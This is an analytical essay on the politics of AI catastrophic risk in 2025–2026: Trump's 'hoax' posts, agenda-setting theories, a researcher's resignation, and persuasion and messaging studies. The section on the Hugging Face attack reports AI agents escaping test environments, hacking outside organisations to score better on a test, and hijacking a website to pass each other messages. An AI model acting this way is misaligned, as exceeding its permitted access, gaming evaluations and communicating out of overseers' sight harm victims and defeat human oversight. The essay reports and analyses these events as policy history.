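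Official language changed less in Brussels and Beijing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of four risks developers should assess. In September 2026 the European Commission called for global rules (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). A Chinese standards committee published a safety framework in 2024 that lists the possibility that AI will seek power and try to take control from humans. A line in a framework commits a government to very little, so these documents are better evidence of which ideas officials consider respectable than of what they will do. But they are evidence against the claim that only Americans talk about losing control of AI.

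### "Hoax"

On 10 September 2026, the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, reporters asked President Trump whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, according to Constantin. He was worried about losing the race with China, and estimated the US lead at about a year.

Four days later Trump went much further, writing in a series of social media posts that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026) describes in *I am the Hoax Buster* how Trump grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic.

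Trump's remarks count as outright denial because he specifically mentioned an AI takeover and the destruction of humanity. But he also told a technology conference by phone that day that "we have to be careful", though not so careful as to stop an industry, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

Some of his allies had already been saying that the alarm was manufactured. David Sacks, his AI adviser, blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated operation tied to the elections and to competition from open-source AI. Campaigners against AI risk do have wealthy donors and coordinate with each other, as do the industry's lobbyists, but this has no bearing on whether the warnings are right. It would also be hard to explain by conspiracy why anonymous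 researchers gave AI Impacts similar answers in 2022.

The administration was less united than the posts suggested. Citing The Atlantic, Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) reports that people saw the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as open to regulation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted Washington to stay out of the way. This second-hand reporting on what officials seemed to think is weak evidence of what they would support.

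The administration's work in November fits the idea of a split. Members of Trump's AI task force met to discuss how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report attacks carried out with AI. According to IBTimes UK, the group's vice-chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, also described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. By then AI agents had attacked other organisations' systems without being told to. Officials treated this small version of the danger the president had called a hoax as a cybersecurity problem, and announced no mandatory rules. This approach lets a government do useful work on a danger without anyone having to contradict the president.

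In a September executive order, Trump also told the government to call AI "Super Intelligence", which the order defined as the technology that federal law already called artificial intelligence. An opinion article in Talking Points Memo argues that this weakens a word campaigners had used for a future danger. A warning that superintelligence is coming sounds odd if the president says it is already here. The argument is plausible, but it would take an experiment to show whether the new name makes people less worried.

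### Why officials may all speak at once

A researcher risks nothing by putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% in an anonymous survey, but a senator who says the same on television may look foolish or anger the party. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people misrepresent their views in public because of how others might react. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used the idea to explain why eastern Europe's communist governments looked secure until 1989 and then collapsed within months. Many citizens had opposed them all along, but few knew how many others did.

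In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a mathematical model in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will join in.

Imagine ten legislators who all privately worry about catastrophic AI risk. Ana will speak out whatever the others do. Ben will speak once one colleague has, Cara once two have, and so on up to Jo, who waits for the other nine. Ana speaks, so Ben does too. Two have now spoken, so Cara joins them, and eventually all ten have spoken.

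Now suppose Ben is slightly more cautious and waits for two colleagues instead of one.

| | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eve | Finn | Gus | Hana | Ian | Jo | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | All ten |
| Ben more cautious | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Only Ana |

Ana still speaks, but Ben and Cara are both waiting for a second person to speak, so nobody follows her. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. A reporter would describe the first group as alarmed and the second as having one eccentric member, although all ten legislators are just as worried in the second group as in the first.

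A small change can also end the silence. If a respected outsider such as Hinton spoke up and counted as the second voice, Ben and Cara would join, then Dev and Eve, and soon everyone else.

The events at AI companies in September 2026 look like the start of such a chain. Coxon resigned with a public warning, and within days colleagues at Anthropic and OpenAI were posting their own. Anonymous signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* two months earlier suggest that some employees had been holding back. But they may also have spoken at the same time because they were reacting to the same news, the recent attack on Hugging Face.

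Anonymous surveys from before the wave help show whether people changed their minds or became more willing to say what they already thought. About half of researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more in 2024, so for them the wave was at least partly a greater willingness to speak. Legislators are harder to judge. According to a count by the head of CeSIA, the number who discuss loss of control in public was growing quickly by mid-2026, but this could be because each legislator who spoke made it easier for others, or because good briefings persuaded them.

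### Has AI risk become a party issue?

Most voters have no time to study AI, so they may rely on what a politician they trust says about it, which political scientists call an elite cue. If leaders of both parties give the same cue, voters on both sides tend to shift their opinions in the same direction. If the leaders disagree, voters who follow politics closely divide along party lines, and their representatives then have to worry about upsetting them.

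Climate change became a more partisan issue in the US. In 1997 about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, 76% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans said so. Voters can also react against politicians they dislike. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that Democrats featured heavily in climate news over those years, and that Republican voters seemed to be moving away from them. If that is right, a warning about AI could lose Republican support just because prominent Democrats repeat it.

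Partisanship also makes silence more likely in the legislators' example. With the original thresholds, all ten members speak. But if Ana, Cara, Eve, Gus and Ian belong to one party and the rest to the other, and members count only speakers from their own party, Ana speaks and nobody follows. Cara needs to hear two members of her party and has heard only Ana. Ben needs to hear one member of his, and none has spoken.

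Trump's posts contained most of what is needed to start this process. He blamed the other party and grouped AI risk with subjects on which Republicans already had a settled view. He also made it more awkward for Republican officials to voice doubts. According to Talking Points Memo, he then said that people who refused to use his new name for AI would be "THE ENEMY".

By late 2026, a clear majority of Republicans still wanted stricter regulation of AI, so most had not followed the president. The gap between liberals and conservatives in fear of extinction has widened because liberals have become more worried, while conservatives' concern has barely changed. If conservatives were taking their cue from the president, their concern should have dropped, though these figures may be too early to show much effect from his posts.

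Axios' *Washington's message to AI execs: please shut up* (October 2026) reports complaints from members of both parties in Congress that AI executives talk too much about catastrophe. Senator Moreno and the unnamed senior Democrat both made this kind of objection. Legislators who want executives to be quiet may still want to regulate them.

AI risk has become partisan in the president's speeches and partly so among voters, but Congress has not yet divided over it along party lines. That could change in January 2027, when Democrats are due to take control of both chambers. If they make AI safety one of their main criticisms of the administration, Republicans who are also worried about it will find it harder to say so.

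## Which events push the issue up the agenda?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems. By early September, 20 members of the US House had signed a letter asking for hearings, but no committee was planning any. Then a little-known researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and within three days dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. The resignation drew more attention than the attack even though only the attack did damage, so attention must depend on more than the amount of harm.

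### Four accounts of attention

Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems get government attention and others do not. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described it as a cycle, with the environment as his main example. Specialists know about a problem for years while the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who also become hopeful that the problem can be fixed. Once they learn what that would cost, many lose interest and another problem takes its place. Agencies set up during the alarm usually survive. If AI follows this cycle, bursts of alarm will fade but leave some institutions behind.

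John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that problems, proposed solutions and politics develop largely separately, in three "streams". When the streams come together, a "policy window" opens for a short time, and people who have had a proposal ready for years attach it to whatever problem is in the news. If he is right, an AI incident will lead to a law only if someone has a workable bill and the people in power want to pass it.

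In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones examine why policy barely changes for decades and then changes a great deal at once. They describe how a small group of specialists and companies ran US nuclear power policy in the 1950s, when most outsiders saw the technology as progress. Once outsiders began to see it less favorably, opponents took their complaints to courts, state governments and other congressional committees, and each new hearing drew in more people. An early sign of the same change in AI policy would be committees and legislators taking up the subject for the first time.

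The last account, Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), covers hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls such an event a focusing event if it is sudden, rare and harmful, and if the public and officials learn of it at about the same time. Its effect depends partly on whether organised groups are ready to use it. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed a law the next year. A break-in at a computer company produces no pictures as striking as those of oil-covered birds, so Birkland's account predicts a weaker reaction to it.

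None of these accounts specifies when attention will rise or fall, so almost any change in attention can be explained afterwards by at least one of them. They are more useful for deciding what to look for, such as visible harm, a bill already written, or a committee new to the subject.

### ChatGPT and the open letters

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. This was a product launch rather than an accident, yet within six months senators were asking AI executives about catastrophe. The pause letter came out in March 2023 and the one-sentence statement about extinction in May. Members of Congress proposed 181 bills on AI in 2023, up from 88 in 2022, according to Stanford University's AI Index. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government, and the Bletchley summit began two days later.

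Congress itself produced very little. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI in the autumn of 2023. In a plan published the following May, he and three colleagues called for $32 billion a year for research and left most of the details of regulation to committees. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

By then talk of catastrophe had faded, although politicians were talking about AI more than ever. The AI Index found that mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries rose by another 21% in 2024. Over roughly the same period, YouGov's measure of concern about extinction fell by ten points, and the international summits turned to other priorities. *What Washington says about AGI* later used one AI model to look up every member of Congress's statements on AI and another to score them. Few members had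 said anything that took artificial general intelligence seriously, and party made little difference. The paper warns that such scores are noisy, but the low level of interest is consistent with the YouGov poll and the summits' change of priorities.

Downs's cycle describes this episode fairly well, and the British and American testing institutes outlasted the alarm, as he would expect. His explanation for the decline fits less well, because hardly anyone had asked the public to give anything up. The novelty may have worn off when no disaster followed. Kingdon's account better explains why Congress passed no broad AI safety law, since Congress had a problem and some interest from both parties but no bill they agreed on. The episode also shows that attention can rise a long way without a disaster.

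### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents apparently did this to do better on the test. OpenAI did not notice for several days, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

The main victim was Hugging Face, which detected tens of thousands of unauthorised actions in its systems, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in MBHB's *AI News Roundup* (2026). Nobody reported any injuries. Hugging Face had to use Chinese models to defend itself because the US government had made American developers limit their models' cybersecurity capabilities.

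The full scale of the attack took weeks to emerge. People first thought one or two agents were responsible. In late August the evaluators at METR found that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

Anthropic's models had also left their test environments and hacked other organisations, in three incidents that the company failed to detect for months. The House members who asked for hearings cited these incidents in their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, and warned of a "much larger catastrophe" if Congress did nothing. On 4 September Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German website in May and used it to leave messages for one another. OpenAI officials had known about the hijacking for weeks without disclosing it.

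Some people responded to the July disclosure straight away. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) reported pressure on the company from within the industry. On 31 July the consumer group Public Citizen called the attack a "historic inflection point" in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) and asked for an investigation. But when Platformer's columnist posted on Bluesky about the agents' behaviour, many users replied that it was a marketing stunt, or that software without intentions was nothing to worry about.

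Congress soon lost interest. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, wrote on 4 September that requests for hearings had come to nothing over the August recess. Members were busy with a budget bill, a war with Iran and their own re-election, and staff told her they had nothing planned.

### The resignation

Jacob Coxon, who was 27, had spent about three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He also gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview.

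In his thread, quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, he called July's Hugging Face attack a warning shot that had made agreements between American developers more viable.

Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic then backed him in public. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* reports that the thread gained attention after Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger soon added that today's models pose little risk of this kind. (KSL puts his estimate of the chance of extinction within a decade at under 10%, but most other reports put it at over 10%.) Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior people at AI companies tend to be more concerned, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could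 Cause Extinction*.

*US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from AI employees and included members who seldom say much about AI. Most of those who spoke were Democrats. Among the Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz said on a daytime talk show that he had read the whole thread and found it highly concerning, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of Congress on AI.

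Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI on 9 September that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and sent it 16 questions. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to the company about the attack the same day. The disclosure was seven weeks old by then, so the resignation seems to have prompted at least some senators to return to it.

Republican congressional leaders showed no such urgency. The House had four working days left before the November election, Solender reported. Speaker Mike Johnson said an emergency session to regulate AI would lose the US the race with China, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*.

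### July and September compared

| | After the July disclosure | After the September resignation |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | 20 House members signed a letter asking for hearings | Dozens called for urgent action within three days |
| Committees | None planning a hearing by 4 September | A Senate subcommittee investigating the July attack |
| Views on X | No comparable figure | More than 70 million in a day, 170 million by late September |

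The first row compares different things, because a member who signs a formal request does more than one who posts on X. The views in the last row count how often the thread appeared on a screen, not how many people read it. A fair comparison would count news stories, searches and congressional statements in the same way for both periods, but nobody seems to have published one.

By mid-2026 the head of CeSIA had counted about 40 members of Congress who publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, and the growth rate he measured would typically add one or two a week. Dozens spoke in September. Some of them had done so before, and some may have meant other risks, but the jump still looks much larger than the existing trend would produce.

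The summer recess doesn't explain the difference either, because both chambers were also away in the week Coxon resigned, and members can post on X from anywhere. The recess better explains the lack of hearings in August.

### The event or the messenger?

Earlier cases help separate the effect of the attack from that of the resignation.

| | No recent attack by AI agents | After the July attack |
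|---|---|---|
| No widely noticed resignation | Little attention in Congress | July–August 2026: a letter from 20 House members |
| Researchers leave and warn the public | 2024: Daniel Kokotajlo leaves OpenAI, 13 people sign "Right to Warn", a few senators write to OpenAI | September 2026: dozens of members call for action |

Congress did not react strongly to the attack alone in July or to a resignation alone in 2024, so it seems to have taken both. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a profile of Coxon, similarly compares his resignation to a match and the earlier incidents to the pile it set alight. But each box of the table holds only one episode, and AI models had become far more capable between 2024 and 2026.

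It is less clear why this messenger succeeded. Seniority can't be the explanation, because more senior people had given similar warnings after the attack without the same effect. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the attack for METR, wrote that it felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. About a day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist warned that AI was advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control it.

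Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter who covered the resignation, gave several reasons in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). Coxon was leaving the industry, had worked at two of the leading companies and made very severe claims. His colleagues agreed with him rather than distancing themselves. The warning also followed several hacks.

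Support from Coxon's colleagues probably mattered a great deal, because it made him hard to dismiss as one unhappy employee. By leaving, he also countered the usual charge that such warnings are advertising. He gave up his Anthropic shares, though he kept some OpenAI shares, which a slowdown could make less valuable. Luck probably helped too, since nobody can reliably predict which post will go viral, and Coxon said the response surprised him.

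### Help with publicity

On 24 September the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY., had been working with Coxon as his thread spread. Its evidence was an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September, and two sources who said they knew of the arrangement. DEY. also works with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose president, Nate Soares, has long warned of extinction. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) adds that, according to Pirate Wires, the firm had booked interviews for Soares in advance to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

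Coxon had told Fox News on 9 September that he had "not at all" worked with third parties. He told the Washington Post that no organisation had helped him promote the announcement before he posted it, though about ten people in a group chat had helped spread it. Neither he nor DEY. answered Pirate Wires' questions.

If the report is right, his answer to Fox News was misleading. The email is dated the day after the resignation, so it doesn't show that the firm planned it. The claim about Soares's interviews would be better evidence that someone knew in advance, but it rests on anonymous sources. RedState, a partisan conservative site, treats the story as damning, while Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* points out that the report does not challenge what Coxon said about the risk.

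The help affects how to interpret the reaction in Congress. A publicist can get a guest onto television, so some of the coverage may reflect good organisation rather than spontaneous alarm. The help is less likely to explain why Hubinger and Marks agreed with him. It would not surprise Birkland, since organised groups usually try to make the most of an event, and opponents of regulation do the same. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that the industry has put millions of dollars into lobbying, advertisements and events. The story about DEY. has become a reason to dismiss the warning, and Wilcox was still using it that way in late November.

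### How the four accounts did in 2026

Birkland's account explains the weak response to the attack fairly well, because the victim was a technology company, there was little to see, and the public learned the details piece by piece. It explains the events of September less well, when a resignation pushed the issue up the agenda as a focusing event is supposed to do.

Kingdon's idea of people waiting with ready-made proposals fits September better. Representative Ted Lieu had introduced a bill weeks earlier to require a way of shutting down AI systems, and he called Coxon's thread "exhibit number 739" for it. OpenAI's head of global affairs used Kingdon's language, writing on 9 September that the "AI policy window is open, for now."

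Some of the signs that Baumgartner and Jones would look for also appeared. Hawley's subcommittee normally deals with disaster management, and Senator Patty Murray, the top Democrat on the committee that allocates federal funding, joined the calls for new rules. This could be the start of a lasting change or a brief burst of attention, and it will take a year or two to see whether these people are still working on AI.

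Downs would expect interest to fade, and there was a slight sign of this within three weeks. In *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, Gold (2026) expected technology executives visiting Washington at the end of September to be celebrated rather than reprimanded. But the White House had opposed broad regulation all along, so her report is better evidence of the administration's attitude than of falling interest.

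### Why the cause is hard to establish

In the fortnight around the resignation, several other things happened that could have made legislators speak out.

| Date in September | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor than its earlier models |
| 4 | Reuters reports the attack on the German website |
| About 7 | OpenAI's chief scientist gives his warning |
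| 8 | Coxon resigns, and colleagues support him |
| 9 | OpenAI asks for mandatory national rules, and California enacts a law on AI auditors |
| 12 | Dario Amodei publishes his first essay on pacing AI |
| 14 | President Trump calls the warnings a hoax |

The election was eight weeks away, and Democrats had an obvious reason to accuse a Republican Congress of inaction. These events also influenced one another. For example, Coxon cited the July attack, and reporters asked politicians about Coxon. It therefore makes little sense to divide the reaction among the events, since one may have had an effect only because another came first.

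The people involved disagree about what prompted even a single bill. Senators Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were drafting one on catastrophic risks. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that sources told Semafor Coxon's resignation largely motivated it. But Thune was already working on the bill in July, when he told Reuters that the effort went back "quite a while", so the resignation can't have started it, though it may have sped it up.

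Similarly, the revision that produced the FRONTIER Act began before the attack, although the act looked like a reaction because House members introduced it in July, soon after the attack became public. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as seven weeks' work on an earlier bill.

Daily records would help more than weekly or monthly ones. If statements in Congress rose on 5 September, the German website is a more likely cause than Coxon, while a jump on 9 September would suggest Coxon was the cause. *Is technology governance changing* separately tracked how much attention the public, federal policymakers and the news media paid to different aspects of AI from 2017 to 2019, to study whether the public influences policymakers. The same method, with a separate category for catastrophe, would show who reacted first in 2026.

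Evidence from other countries could help rule out the election as the main cause. If British and Canadian members of parliament also began to speak out on 9 September, the American midterms can't be the whole explanation. A pollster who was already interviewing people that week could compare answers from before and after the thread, as long as the two groups were otherwise similar. Dates on early drafts would show which bills predate the event their sponsors now cite.

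This would rule out some of the explanations, almost any of which can now be made to sound convincing. It would not show what Congress would have done if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic.

### Do governments need a warning shot?

Many people who worry about AI expect governments to act only after a warning shot, an incident serious enough to reveal the danger but not so serious that it is too late to respond. Others doubt that such an incident will come, or that it would be enough.

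Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2017 that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence. He drew on a 1960s experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm matters mainly because it makes leaving the room socially acceptable, and less because it tells people about a fire. He expected that no event would do the same for AI, and that people would stay calm because those around them were calm, until it was too late.

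The reaction on Bluesky in July fits his argument, as people saw the warning signs and explained them away. The reaction in September fits it less well, because once Coxon and Hubinger had spoken, dozens of legislators evidently felt able to say that they were alarmed too. But anyone who still preferred to stay calm could copy the president or the House leadership, so this was a much weaker signal than a fire alarm.

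Governments sometimes act on AI risk without a disaster. Congress took up the subject in 2023 and 2026 without any deaths, and the EU and California have both passed rules for frontier developers without waiting for an AI catastrophe. Still, several of the policymakers whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed thought that only a disaster moves governments, and the oil spill law is one of many examples of a disaster doing so. Whether the US would adopt strict national limits without one is still an open question, which the events of September 2026 did not settle.

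Soares doubts that even a disaster would make governments act. In a 2022 essay he pointed to Covid-19, which killed millions of people without leading governments to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In May 2025 Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for such research. That weakens the example, but the order took five years and covered only one country. The House leadership's response in 2026 is what Soares would have predicted. But the July attack was small and hurt nobody physically, so it is weak evidence of how governments would react to an AI disaster that killed thousands.

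In August 2026, between the attack and the resignation, one campaigner argued that no warning shot is needed. On this view, most politicians are inattentive rather than indifferent, and more of them become worried every year. They could wait for a disaster before dealing with oil spills because their own lives were not at stake, but a single AI disaster could kill everyone, including them. The campaigner therefore saw the closest comparison as nuclear weapons, which governments took extremely seriously before anyone had set one off.

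Events the following month supported part of this argument, when Coxon's warning got more members of Congress to speak than the attack had. But he had an actual attack to point to, and his warning might have done much less without it. The nuclear comparison also supports the argument only in part. Governments that understood the bomb early built it as fast as they could, and after the war the US and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament but could not agree on how. The argument also depends on politicians believing that they are in danger. Trump had heard the warnings by mid-September, and he called them a hoax.

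## Can arguments and messages change minds?

Researchers have tested whether forecasters, AI experts and the public take catastrophic AI risk more seriously when someone explains it well, as campaigners often assume they will. People who already know the arguments hardly change their minds, even after weeks of discussion. Newcomers seem to change theirs more easily, but researchers rarely check whether the change lasts.

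### A tournament of forecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a US nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). The participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives for both accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons.

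After months of argument, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction caused by AI, which the AI experts put at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

A follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a second-hand account. This is a reason to trust their AI timelines less, but not much reason to doubt their extinction estimates, because AI could improve quickly without killing anyone.

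### Eight weeks of argument

The tournament's forecasters may not have argued for long enough, or may not have understood each other. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which the institute released in 2024, describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts, and the institute found them through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

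| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

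The worried group's estimate fell by five percentage points, and the sceptics' rose by 0.02 percentage points. The worried group's final estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they changed their estimates.

The two sides agreed that very capable AI was coming this century. They disagreed about how long it would then take AI to far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants reasoned from what happened to many large mammals when a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to trust an argument with many steps.

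The institute found that each side could summarise the other's case well. One reader of the results was less sure, and pointed out that the worried group's own summary began with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, which the sceptics had left out of their version.

Participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even that answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for a typical pair. Another informative question for both sides was whether their peers would change their minds.

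The sceptics said theory didn't persuade them but real demonstrations would. The peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), came out before the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which METR investigated. That attack would be a good reason to ask all 22 participants again.

This stubbornness may not be unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. Asked whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and most of the rest said it was complicated. The institute also picked its participants because they disagreed strongly, so its result is weak evidence about people who have never thought about the subject.

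### Experts and newcomers

Field's survey of AI experts included a short experiment in which each participant read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings, one each by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a Wired article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

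Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 of the 111 experts continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, it suggests that five minutes of reading won't greatly change an expert's view.

A public talk had a clearer effect. In March 2026 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power rose from 50.5% to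 56.9%.

| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who knew less changed their minds more, which fits the results from forecasters and experts. But the audience was unusual. They had chosen to attend a talk with that title, and their average estimate beforehand was about three times that of the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Another 40 people took the first survey but not the second, and they may have been the least impressed. The study had no comparison group, the speaker was one of its authors, and the second survey took place the same evening.

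Results also depend on how researchers measure a change of mind. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risk, and 79% then said they had become more concerned. At Harvard, people gave an estimate before and after, and 61% gave the same answer both times. People who have just read a warning may say out of politeness that it worried them, so Wilson's figure is probably too high.

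### Jobs, children or extinction?

Many campaigners now think they should talk to the public about something other than extinction. The main evidence comes from a survey conducted in October 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one that would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, and the one that would make them least likely to act.

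Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method is good at ranking messages because people can't call all of them important, but it can't measure how persuasive any of them is. A participant who would never sign a petition still has to choose a favourite, and one who finds all four messages alarming still has to call one the weakest. So the messages about existential risk and jobs may each have had some effect or none. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about a subject, and a single odd line about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

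Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and his team had already argued that talk of extinction puts people off. One of their reasons is that reminders of death make people defensive. They admit they haven't tested this for AI. About 20 laboratories tried to repeat a classic experiment on reminders of death and found little or no effect.

Their own results also complicate the advice to avoid talking about catastrophe, because messages about one kind of catastrophe, weapons of mass destruction, did moderately well. People in the focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, since many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore score best in testing and still prompt few calls to Congress.

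*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay that takes the same side, cites a larger trial from March 2026. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies campaigning, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to groups and asked how willing they were to act on different AI harms. Random assignment makes the trial stronger than a ranking exercise, but it still relied on people's own reports of their willingness.

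Making a danger seem closer may not make people much more worried about it. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Americans read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who read the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than the others. If the same is true of catastrophe, campaigners gain little by naming an early date, and they lose credibility if the date passes without one.

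Campaigners can combine several themes in one message, including catastrophe, without losing their audience. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of liberal and conservative men and women and recorded their reactions as they listened. In the firm's *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the story that worked with all four groups began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It moved on to the attack on Hugging Face, then to future catastrophes, and ended with what the government could do. Focus groups are small, and a story people like in one may not change their minds.

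### The same words from someone else

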